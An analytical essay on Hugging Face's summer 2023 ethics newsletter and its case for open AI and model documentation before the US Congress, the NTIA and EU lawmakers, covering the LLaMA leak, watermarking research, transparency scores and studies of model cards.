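# Hugging Face's Summer 2023 Ethics Newsletter and Its Case for Open AI in Washington

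## The newsletter and Hugging Face's policy work in summer 2023

"Hugging Face Goes to Washington and Other Summer 2023 Musings" is the fifth issue of the Ethics and Society Newsletter, which the New York AI company Hugging Face publishes on its blog. The issue covers the company's testimony to the US Congress and its other policy work that summer, and argues for openness and documentation in AI governance. This account is based on the hearing record and the company's filings, not on the newsletter's text.

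### The company and its newsletter

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where anyone can publish and download AI models, datasets and small demonstration apps. The company began in 2016 as a chatbot maker, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. In June 2023, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, testified in the House of Representatives that users had shared more than 200,000 open models on the Hub, including 5,000 in the previous week, along with 50,000 datasets and 100,000 apps. His figures appear in the official record of the hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hugging Face counted over 3 million models in its mid-2026 documentation, about fifteen times as many as Delangue reported.

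Investors had valued Hugging Face at $2 billion in 2022, VentureBeat reported. The venture firm Lux Capital led the company's latest funding round, and a Lux partner testified at the same hearing as Delangue in June. So the company had a large financial stake in whether governments would keep letting people publish models freely.

The newsletter started on 22 September 2022. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) named three founding values: collaboration, responsibility and transparency. It added reproducibility, a value researchers brought with them when they began keeping their models and data on the Hub. Transparency was meant in the fairly concrete sense that people who program in the open have their code, and the choices in it, attached to a named account where strangers can criticise it. The newsletter offered no general list of principles and favoured arguing project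 by project.

Hugging Face planned an issue of the newsletter for every solstice and equinox. Its ethics page lists the second, third and fourth issues, which covered bias, openness, and bias in image generators. Judging by the titles, the fifth was the first to focus on lawmakers. The sixth, on data quality, did not come out until June 2024, when the newsletter was clearly no longer keeping to its seasonal schedule.

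The people who produce the newsletter series call themselves the "Ethics and Society regulars", an open group from across the company. They thought it critical not to be a dedicated team, because everyone at the company should share responsibility for the ethical stakes of its work. Hugging Face describes its policy work similarly. On its policy page, it credits the filings to researchers, developers and lawyers, and contrasts this with companies that leave such work to a communications or global-affairs department.

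Hugging Face (2025) dates its Machine Learning and Society team to June 2022, before the first newsletter. The team grew out of BigScience, an open research project with more than a thousand participants. By November 2023 the company also had a Head of Global Policy, Irene Solaiman, who gave evidence to the House of Lords. The people who made the company's case to governments seem to have also worked on the tools it recommended. Margaret Mitchell, its chief ethics scientist, had pioneered the model card, and Solaiman was the lead author of the newsletter on openness. Their involvement gave the filings technical detail that a lobbyist would have struggled to supply, but it also meant that the company was often recommending its own practices.

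### Some terms

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the data and code are public. Meta's Llama 2 is an example: the parameters are available and the training data is not. (The team wanted to share what the data was and the lawyers refused, according to Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, a Hugging Face researcher's post written in support of the fifth newsletter.)

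*Open-source* AI is a stronger label. It means AI whose parts people may freely use, study, change and share, though people disagree about how many of the parts must be public. Hugging Face calls StarCoder open source. StarCoder is the code-writing model from BigCode, a project Hugging Face led with the software company ServiceNow. But its "responsible AI" licence limits users to the intended uses, and someone who takes "freely use" literally would object. People used the term loosely in 2023. US senators, for example, called Meta's first LLaMA model open source, although Meta had offered it only to researchers it approved.

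A *model card* is a document published with a model that states its intended uses, training data, test results and limits. LLaMA had one, and the same senators complained about how little it contained. A *datasheet* is the equivalent for a dataset and states why and how the data was collected, how it was processed and what it is for. According to the Interconnects post, Hugging Face bought human ratings from outside vendors to train chat models without fully knowing the raters' pay and working conditions, and asked for US-only workers as "a damage control measure". A proper datasheet for those ratings would record the US-only restriction and what Hugging Face did not know about the raters' pay and conditions.

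*Gating* means requiring users to request access or accept terms before they can download something. Meta's approval list for LLaMA was an example. *Staged release* means publishing a system in steps, so that problems can surface before the most capable version is out. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing the smallest version first and the largest nine months later.

### Ethical openness

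Hugging Face calls its position "ethical openness". Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, told the House committee that a fully closed system keeps out researchers and auditors and can hide illegal or harmful data, while a fully open one can attract malicious users. He therefore proposed sharing widely, with three layers of protection.

The first layer is institutional policy, chiefly documentation: model cards, datasheets, and "governance cards" that record how a project made its decisions. The second is technical safeguards, for which Delangue cited gating in his written testimony and staged releases when he spoke. The third is community safeguards, above all moderation by Hub users. In his spoken testimony, he called these community "incentives" and added datasets that people can opt into or out of.

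The moderation layer is the one that Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains most fully. A logged-in user who thinks a model breaks the content guidelines can flag it and write down why. The flag opens a public conversation on the model's own page, and the company asks the owner to make reasonable efforts to respond. If the community flags a model as high-risk, the company considers four steps:

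- making the model less visible in feeds and trending lists,
- asking the owner to turn on gating,
- asking the owner to make the model private,
- disabling access.

Two of the four measures are requests to the person who published the model. Hugging Face can take the other two itself, but they work only on the Hub. Delangue told TIME that Hugging Face can enforce community standards that stop harmful models from proliferating. It can do so on its own site, but it can't control a copy that someone has already downloaded or a model that spreads by some other route.

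The Interconnects post is unusually frank about how firmly the company applied the idea to its own models. The author's group was trying to reproduce ChatGPT in the open, and with each trial release it adjusted the user interface to warn that the model "can and will output harmful text". The author doubted that a warning was enough, and asked at what point it would be right to publish nothing. The group held back models that weren't capable enough, but had not considered as seriously holding them back for safety. "We still prioritize capabilities over safety", the author wrote, and attributed this to what open-source developers, the community that the company largely serves, choose to work on. One researcher's reflections can't establish how the whole company behaved, but they do come from inside it, and the author praised Hugging Face for encouraging such candour.

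### Why openness was in dispute

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, to approved researchers. Within days someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the leak had happened and what Meta had done to prepare for it.

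The letter is more balanced than its reputation suggests. The senators granted that open access lets a large community find and fix weaknesses, allows research that closed systems such as GPT-4 make difficult, and keeps a few big firms from dominating the field. They acknowledged that people had abused closed systems too, including ChatGPT. They objected to the loss of control after release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can respond to abuse by changing the model or cutting off a user, but it can't take back public files that a bad actor has already downloaded.

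The senators backed this with a small comparison. When asked to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. That is evidence about the two products' refusal training, which is separate from whether the weights are public, though Meta could no longer add the missing training to the copies in circulation. The senators' deepfake statistic is weaker evidence. They wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the title of the article they cited makes a different claim, that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

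The senators criticized LLaMA's model card and research paper as "sparse" on testing and on steps against abuse, and noted that OpenAI had published far more about its closed models than Meta had about the downloadable LLaMA. This was awkward for Hugging Face because advocates of openness tend to assume that open release and transparency go together. The leak also exposed a weakness in the second layer of ethical openness, since gated access fails as soon as one person with access shares the files.

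The senators gave Meta until 15 June to say what risk assessments it had made, how it had vetted researchers, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on its own servers instead. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI just as Congress was making AI regulation a priority. But later in June, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta was preparing to make LLaMA available for commercial use.

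The pressure continued into September, when Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law. According to Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), the law would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body under a licensing scheme, and would let individuals sue over certain harms. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act and had not yet settled what it would require of people who publish models openly.

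### The summer's filings and the Senate forum

Hugging Face put its case to American, British and European authorities in a little over three months.

| Date in 2023 | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Sent a comment on AI accountability to the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency |
| 22 June | Delangue testified to the House science committee |
| June | Answered the UK government's white paper on AI regulation |
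| 26 July | Published a position paper on the EU's AI Act |
| September | Answered a House of Lords inquiry into large language models |
| 13 September | Delangue attended the first Senate AI Insight Forum |

Delangue appeared in the House sixteen days after the LLaMA letter. Unlike the Senate forum, this was an ordinary public hearing with a printed record.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought committee hearings were too slow for AI, so he announced a series of private sessions, which he hosted with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the chamber, at the first session. The guests included Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Around 60% of the guests were well-known figures from large technology companies. The trade association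 CDIA, working from news accounts, also lists Delangue, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher who had testified beside Delangue in June.

The organisers excluded the press and the public, and did not allow senators to ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who had criticised the guest list before the meeting, saying it was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". Senator Cynthia Lummis had expected a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot, and people at a later session told Miller that the format let guests speak more freely than a hearing would.

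Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should regulate AI. They disagreed about how, with some wanting a new agency and others preferring to rely on existing bodies such as NIST, the federal standards institute. Mintz reports, from Schumer's remarks to the press, that the guests discussed the pros and cons of open-source models. Who said what about them is mostly unknown, because the public has only official statements, leaks and what guests chose to repeat. But Delangue submitted a written statement, which Hugging Face publishes with its other policy papers.

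Schumer's series had reached nine sessions and 165 guests by December, according to Fortune (2023). Mitchell represented Hugging Face at the fourth, a two-hour session with sixteen guests in November. Miller asked her afterwards which other topics she wished the group had discussed. She replied "EVERYTHING" and named data first, including whether the people it came from had consented.

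## The testimony to Congress and its case for open models

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology heard five witnesses on 22 June 2023, in a session of about two hours. Delangue testified alongside Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation; Shahin Farshchi, a partner at Lux Capital; Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard; and Dewey Murdick, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, told the hearing about Lux's investment in Hugging Face when he introduced Delangue.

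Taken together, Delangue's written and spoken statements make roughly this argument:

1. If people outside a company can get hold of a model and its training data, they can study and audit it.
2. Their work uncovers flaws and produces safeguards that others can use.
3. Wide access also lets small companies build products, which spreads the economic gains, and it helps universities, nonprofits and lawmakers counterbalance large firms.

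The first two steps are about safety and the third is about money and power. Evidence for one claim does little for the other.

In his written testimony, Delangue softened his concession about malicious users by adding that people can misuse any system, open or closed. That is true, but it doesn't help a lawmaker judge which is worse. He offered ethical openness as the remedy but didn't say how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should withhold it. His spoken opening statement left out the concession.

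### From access to safety

Chowdhury gave the best example of outsiders finding flaws. When she worked at Twitter, her team opened one of the company's models, which decided how to crop photos, to public scrutiny. Members of the public found two problems that her team of PhDs had not thought of. Adding a single dot to a photo could change the crop, and the model tended to cut out people in camouflage because they blended into the background.

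Twitter had organised a contest to find those flaws, though, and most open releases have no such contest. In *Open (For Business)*, a critique published two months after the hearing, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) point to Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption software OpenSSL. About two-thirds of the world's websites relied on OpenSSL, and anyone could read its code. But the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw, which could expose passwords, went unnoticed partly because nobody was paying for audits. Widder and colleagues agree in general that openness can help safety, but argue that its advocates also have to explain who will do the checking and who will pay. Auditing AI is harder still, because an auditor can't tell from a large model's code and documentation how it will behave in a given setting.

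For step 2, Delangue's main example was research on watermarking at the University of Maryland. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a way to hide a statistical pattern in text while a model is writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it picks the next. The watermark goes in between the scoring and the picking:

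1. A random-number generator, seeded with the previous token, splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model picks its next token as usual.

Where one word is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus changes very little. Where many words would do, the text drifts towards green. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without having the model. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, and *γ* is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, the test is

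*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

A high *z* means that the text has far more green tokens than chance would produce. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, a 36-token text would have 9 green tokens on average by chance, but one sample had 28. The probability of this happening by chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. In a larger test, the group generated 200-token passages with a version of OPT, a language model that Meta had released openly. The detector caught 98.4% of them, at a threshold where about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would trigger a false alarm.

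Access mattered because a researcher has to change the model's scores for possible next words before it picks one. Someone who only receives finished text from a company's server can't do that. With OPT, a university group could do the work without the developer's cooperation, and Hugging Face then helped build public tools for the technique.

But the research needed access to a model's weights, which is possible without publishing them. For a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments on LLaMA, the model whose leak had alarmed the senators, under Meta's research licence. They tested whether the watermark survives rewriting, and used a closed model, GPT-3.5, as one of the rewriters. When human volunteers tried to remove the watermark, the detector could still find it, given about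 800 tokens on average. Restricted access to LLaMA and a public interface to GPT-3.5 were enough for most of this work.

Whoever runs the model also has to switch the watermark on, and a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave it off. The first Maryland paper presents its method as a framework for proprietary models. In a 2024 comment to the NTIA, Hugging Face itself listed watermarking among the things a company can do when it serves a model through its own interface. So an open model helped researchers develop a safeguard that works best on closed ones. That's a good argument for giving researchers access, but it doesn't show that an open model is safer once everyone has it.

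In its 2024 comment, Hugging Face distinguished between the breadth of access, or how many different kinds of people can examine a model, and its scale. This distinction would have helped Delangue in 2023. The company wrote that an independent organisation could achieve breadth without scale by granting access to well-motivated research projects. This is the strongest form of the safety argument, but it supports gated access about as well as open release.

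### The Stanford scores

Delangue's other main piece of evidence was a week-old Stanford assessment. He told the committee that Stanford had found BLOOM, the language model from the BigScience project that Hugging Face helped to run, to be the model most compliant with the EU's draft AI Act.

In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) found 22 requirements in the European Parliament's version of the act for developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They kept the 12 they could judge from public information, of which three concern data, two computing, four the model itself and three deployment. The two lead authors separately scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum total of 48, and the whole group then settled the differences.

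| Model | Developer | Stanford's release category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience / Hugging Face | Open | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Restricted or closed | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Restricted or closed | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Restricted or closed | 7 |

Tech Brew (2023) reported the scores for BLOOM, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA, and The Decoder reported GPT-NeoX's. Anthropic's score comes from Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), which put the German company Aleph Alpha last with 5. Delangue said in his written testimony that only BigScience had scored "above 75%", but its score of 36 out of 48 is exactly 75%.

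The test's design favoured open developers to some extent. Developers can score well on data sources and energy use by publishing them, but get no credit for careful work they keep private. EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out some of the most substantive requirements because there was too little public information to judge them.

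But the deployment requirements favored closed models, since a developer has trouble monitoring a model that anyone can download. PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12 on those requirements. LLaMA, whose weights researchers could download, ranked below both PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The grading rewarded disclosure, and publishing weights is only one kind, so a closed company could have raised its score a good deal without releasing them. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42, which suggested to the Stanford group that both open and closed developers could achieve high compliance.

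Delangue wrote that open systems "can be" more compliant than closed ones, and the scores support that claim. They provide much less evidence about safety. According to Axios, open models did better on transparency and closed models did better on risk mitigation. The draft required developers to explain which risks they had failed to mitigate and why, but none of the ten, including BigScience, did so.

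### A release that nobody can undo

Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how the country could keep basic research open without spreading dangerous information. Matheny answered that people were only beginning to learn how the largest models could help with cyberweapons, biological weapons and mass disinformation. He recommended mandatory testing before anyone published or open-sourced such a model, because after release "we're unable to take it back". The testing would include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. He had already told Lucas that people may not know the uses of these models well enough in advance to regulate by use alone.

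Delangue replied a few minutes later that secrecy and obstacles to open science slow the United States more than they slow China. He said this had been happening for several years but gave no evidence.

Delangue's reply doesn't address Matheny's objection. Matheny had asked for a test, and a model that passed could still be released with its weights. Delangue would have needed to argue that the tests wouldn't work or that their benefits wouldn't justify the burden. Matheny's proposal also covered only the largest models, so it would probably have exempted nearly everything on the Hub. In fairness to Delangue, Babin had just asked another witness about overregulation, and there was little time left.

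By 2024 the company had a better answer. In its comment to the NTIA, Hugging Face argued that a model adds to danger if it opens a new line of attack, makes attacks cheaper, and gives attackers something they couldn't build for themselves. It then named three further conditions under which open weights can be riskier than a company-run interface:

- the attacker needs to retrain the model in ways the interface doesn't allow,
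- software can easily recognise the harmful output as harmful,
- the company's safeguards hold up against simple tricks.

This argument does address the marginal risk of open weights, as a reply to Matheny needed to. At the time, people were getting around chatbots' safeguards fairly easily, so the third condition often failed. But the second and third conditions depend on how well closed companies can police their own products, so open weights look worse by comparison as those companies improve.

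The company also nearly conceded Matheny's point about irreversibility in its comment. It said that platform moderation can drastically reduce a risky model's availability, but acknowledged that updates and removals on file-sharing networks often depend on reaching users in some other way.

The testimony also observed that a comparable open model had followed every prominent closed model of recent years. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface in 2021, and the weights of BLOOM and OPT were released in 2022. If that pattern holds, withholding a model only delays the spread of its capabilities. The delay might still be useful if people use the time to prepare.

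In July 2024, the NTIA published a report on open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed, but it did not call for immediate restrictions. As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. That small gap makes Matheny's worry more pressing, because dangerous abilities that appear in closed models may soon appear in models that nobody can recall. His remedy is also weaker when the leading developers are in China, since an American testing rule would not by itself bind them.

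### Copying, and who leads

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who called himself "a recovering computer science major", said that on balance he supported open source. He asked how America could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything.

Delangue answered that American companies had built their products on openly published research, above all "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, which is the T in ChatGPT. He thought the American lead had begun to shrink as the field became less open. Lieu said he was happy for research to be open but was concerned about products. He described an immigrant chip designer in his district who Lieu thought had come to the United States partly because its laws would stop people from copying the chip. Before moving on to another subject, Lieu added that he couldn't see how companies would make money if they gave everything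 away.

I would not count the history as an answer to Lieu's question.

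## Documentation as a way to hold developers to account

Delangue wanted some AI systems to be open and all of them to be documented. In his written testimony, he gave documentation three goals: encouraging responsible development, making developers consider values they might otherwise overlook, and leaving a record for review.

### How writing things down might change behaviour

Documentation encourages responsible development largely through fear of embarrassment. A developer who writes down a model's risks knows that customers and critics will read them, and would rather fix or drop the model than publish a bad record. Hugging Face had made this argument ten days earlier in its comment to the NTIA, which said technologists "will generally not want to show poor work or bad results". But a developer can also avoid embarrassment by leaving the risk out. Where disclosure is voluntary, a developer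 who reports a serious flaw may look worse than a rival who never tested for it.

Documentation can make developers think even if no one else reads it. A developer working through a template reaches a question about whom the model might harm and changes the design because of the answer. This works only if the question comes up while the design can still change and the person answering it makes the design choices. Delangue also told the committee that Hugging Face offers easy tools that generate documentation. These tools make model cards quicker to write, but a developer who lets software fill in a section may skip the thinking that the section should have prompted.

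Auditors, regulators and journalists can use a developer's documentation to compare what the developer knew with what it did. They often read it months or years later, after something has gone wrong. Accountability fails if the developer never recorded the decision or threw the record away. Less obviously, it also fails if the reader finds the problem but has no power to act on it.

### The comment to the NTIA

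In April 2023 the NTIA published 34 questions about how to hold AI companies accountable. Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman wrote Hugging Face's response, which the company's *AI Policy @🤗* summarizes in three recommendations.

One of Hugging Face's recommendations is to hold developers to account at every stage of development. It said assessments are most useful when a developer first shares a dataset or model, when someone builds it into another system, and when that system goes into use. For example, when a language dataset is first used to train a content-moderation system, the developer should reassess how the dataset describes marginalised groups and add the results to its documentation, where the next user will find them.

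The work is spread out because the people at the end of the chain often can't fix the problems they find. A company that deploys a chatbot can filter its answers, but it didn't choose the training data. In its summary, Hugging Face warned that assessing only the deployed product risks "incentivizing surface-level compliance" while deeper problems go on to cause significant harm. The full comment describes a similar problem, in which developers often patch the failures people report without fixing the cause, which also makes the failures hard for investigators to reproduce. Hugging Face therefore wanted companies to mark each change of model version clearly and, ideally, to let users go back to earlier versions.

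The company also recommended combining internal requirements with outside access. It considered documentation an internal mechanism that was necessary but not sufficient, because a small, mostly technical team can analyse only so much, especially when its main job is to make the product perform well. It noted that outsiders had been instrumental in exposing bias in commercial face recognition, image generators and chatbots. Access could be open to the public, to researchers and auditors who work with the system, or only to accredited auditors. The company held that trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements could not override the need to share technical details with an external auditor.

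The comment's last recommendation was to involve as many kinds of people as possible, including journalists, advocacy groups and the people an AI system affects. Hugging Face wrote that expecting companies to understand a technology's full social impact and settle conflicts of values by themselves was unrealistic and "contrary to democratic values". For the same reason, it proposed a central, preferably open repository of audits, so that advocacy groups could help interpret the results and auditors would not keep re-examining the same components.

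This is a more demanding position than one might expect from a company that hosts other people's models. Hugging Face even said in its comment that nobody should commercially deploy a model without evaluating its performance and risks. But it also asked the government to watch the cost of legal compliance, which large companies can absorb much more easily than universities or small firms, and to carefully choose the threshold for compulsory formal certification.

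### BigCode's three documents

BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, published a model card, dataset documentation and a governance card. A software company that builds StarCoder into a product might hire an auditor.

| Document | What it records | A question the auditor could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, limitations, training and test results | Is the company using StarCoder for something BigCode meant it to do? |
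| Dataset documentation | Where the code came from, when BigCode collected it and how it filtered it | Could code that a programmer published last month be in the training data? |
| Governance card | How the project was organised and how it made decisions, including decisions about data | What did BigCode decide to do about personal details that programmers had left in their code? |

The model card can establish what BigCode intended, but not how StarCoder behaves in a product built after BigCode wrote the card. Finding that out requires a new test, so Hugging Face wanted an assessment each time someone reuses a component.

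The dataset documentation is easier to check, because an auditor can often compare it with the data itself. According to Hugging Face, BigCode released datasets and models in full wherever it could and gave access case by case where privacy was a stronger concern. For data that outsiders can't see in full, Hugging Face proposed that developers at least disclose when they collected it, where it came from, and how they processed it.

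The governance card covers things an auditor could hardly work out from the model or the data. Hugging Face cited its section on data governance to support the claim that the most efficient privacy protection comes from how developers select, process and manage data. The card is also the hardest of the three to verify. An auditor can look for personal details that BigCode failed to remove, but can't tell from the dataset who argued for what, or which alternatives the project turned down.

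### What 250,000 model cards contained

Delangue told the committee that Hugging Face led by example, "with over 250,000 model cards" on its platform. A month later, the company's position paper on the EU's AI Act gave the same figure for the number of models it hosted. Most of those models had no card, so the two numbers should not have matched.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories they found on the Hub as of 1 October 2022. Two of the eight authors worked at Hugging Face. They counted a model as having a card if its repository contained a README file, the standard place for a description, and found 32,111, or about 43%. The number of repositories was doubling roughly every 22 weeks and had reached 145,306 by early March 2023. At that rate there would have been a little under 240,000 by the day of the hearing, so Delangue's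 figure looks like a count of models. If the share with cards had stayed the same, the Hub would have had over 100,000 cards.

In the company's defence, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, though having a card doesn't mean a model was well documented.

Liang and colleagues then searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that signal each standard section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
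|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote about how they had built a model far more often than about where it fails. This makes it harder to hold them to account through embarrassment, which depends on them publishing unflattering information. The shares of model cards with training and environmental sections were rising over time, while the shares with other sections were falling. About 85% of the environmental sections came from automated model-building tools and matched the wording of the tools' templates. An automatic carbon estimate may well be better than none, and it adds to the public record, but it's weak evidence that a developer considered emissions.

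The same group tested whether adding documentation affects downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. The new cards made no visible difference for the first 26 models. For the other 16, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suspected that the Thanksgiving holiday had hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but with samples this small the result is suggestive at best.

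Downloads also don't measure whether developers are held to account. The time spent on each card is more useful to know. It was only about 40 minutes, so lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving a popular model undocumented. However, the writer had not built the models, and a card written by someone else can inform users but can't make the developer reconsider anything.

### Newer measurements

Later studies used different samples and methods, so their results can't be combined with the 2022 figures to show a trend. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the Hub and found that more than 90% covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially. It also found 947 different section names, with usage information appearing under 97 of them, which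 makes it difficult to compare models in bulk.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2.94 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. A program then tried to fill in an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into a model, for each one. On average it could complete only 19.5% of the model-card part. It found a licence for 73% of the models and a named dataset for 39%. A human reader would get higher figures, because a careful paragraph about a model's limits doesn't count if the program can't extract it. But the results show how little a regulator could learn by running software over the whole Hub.

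*AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that more popular models and datasets tend to have more complete cards. But in a sample of 18 popular model cards, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found only 12 that discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The other six covered none of these, though cards for popular models should be among the best.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the big developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its flagship model, from the sources of its data to the effects of its use. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

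Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, explains that the team added indicators and made several others stricter, and the list of companies changed too. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs had published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, and a year later it no longer did. The 2024 improvement also came partly because companies were asked for information. In reports they prepared for the index, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Outside pressure can therefore produce disclosure, but companies may stop disclosing when nothing requires it.

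The split among open developers is the most awkward result for Hugging Face's wider case. As a group they scored above average, but Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30.

The scores also depend heavily on what the scorers look for. Mamirov and colleagues, who gave 45% of their marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, put xAI among the companies with about 80%. In the Stanford index, which has 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs, xAI got 14 and tied for last place. A law that required "transparency" without specifying what companies must disclose would let them choose the version they do well on.

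### Whether anyone can check a card

All of these studies measured whether developers had written something down, but none could establish across thousands of models whether it was true. An unverified card is the developer's own account, and there is reason to doubt some of these accounts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got.

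Summarizing its NTIA comment in 2023, Hugging Face said that outsiders need access to internal processes and development choices to verify claims and documentation. On this view, readers don't have to trust a model card, because they can test its claims on an open model.

The answer works well for some entries. Anyone with the weights can rerun a benchmark or look for a bias that the card doesn't mention. But a good score means little if the test questions were in the training data, and the weights alone usually won't show whether they were. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Checking the overlap properly requires the data, which many developers of open-weight models keep private. Checking other entries, such as what a company paid its data workers, would require payroll records or interviews. The company's reply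 therefore supports opening the data and the records as well as the model, at least to auditors, but most of what people call open AI doesn't provide that access.

### What the NTIA took up

The NTIA published its accountability report in March 2024, after receiving more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, described accountability as a chain in which documentation, disclosure and access make independent evaluations possible, and those evaluations lead to consequences through liability, regulation or the market. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the report's introduction, states, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable."

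The agency agreed with much of what Hugging Face had written about documentation. It recommended that federal agencies work with others to improve standard disclosures, including model cards and datasheets. It wanted developers to keep their records while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. It also proposed a government registry of AI audits, similar to the repository in Hugging Face's comment.

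NTIA's chapter on this subject, *AI System Disclosures* (2024), cites that comment in four footnotes, mostly in lists of organisations that publish model cards or support them. It also describes BLOOMZ, a BigScience model, as more fully documented than its rivals, with a concise model card, a detailed dataset card and a technical paper. Meta's card for the first LLaMA gave percentages for each source of training data, but its card for Llama 2 mentioned only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The agency complained that such differences make it hard for readers to tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

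Many commenters asked for similar things, so the footnotes can't show that Hugging Face changed the agency's position. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) took a similar position on outside access without citing the company. The agency thought that a researcher looking for discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, and it noted commenters' view that judging the damage from malicious use may take much deeper access. It wanted developers to vet researchers before letting them see sensitive components, which is closer to gated access than to open release.

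For high-risk systems, the NTIA went beyond disclosure. Goodman recommended that agencies require independent evaluations and inspections as needed. The report also had a chapter on consequences, such as paying damages, losing customers or having to answer to a regulator. Hugging Face had written at length about documentation and access but gave consequences only a few lines, on liability, privacy law and a person's right to inspect a decision that affects them.

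## What Hugging Face asked lawmakers to do, and what they did

In Brussels, Hugging Face had a draft law to respond to, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered high-risk AI systems and applied to models only when someone built them into such a system. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with a new Article 28b, which listed duties for every provider of a foundation model.

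On 26 July Hugging Face published a position paper on the draft with Creative Commons, GitHub, the think tank Open Future, and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION. Hugging Face's *Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act* lists five recommendations:

1. Define "AI component", a term Parliament had used without a definition.
2. Make clear that developers don't come under the Act by building open-source components together and putting them in public repositories.
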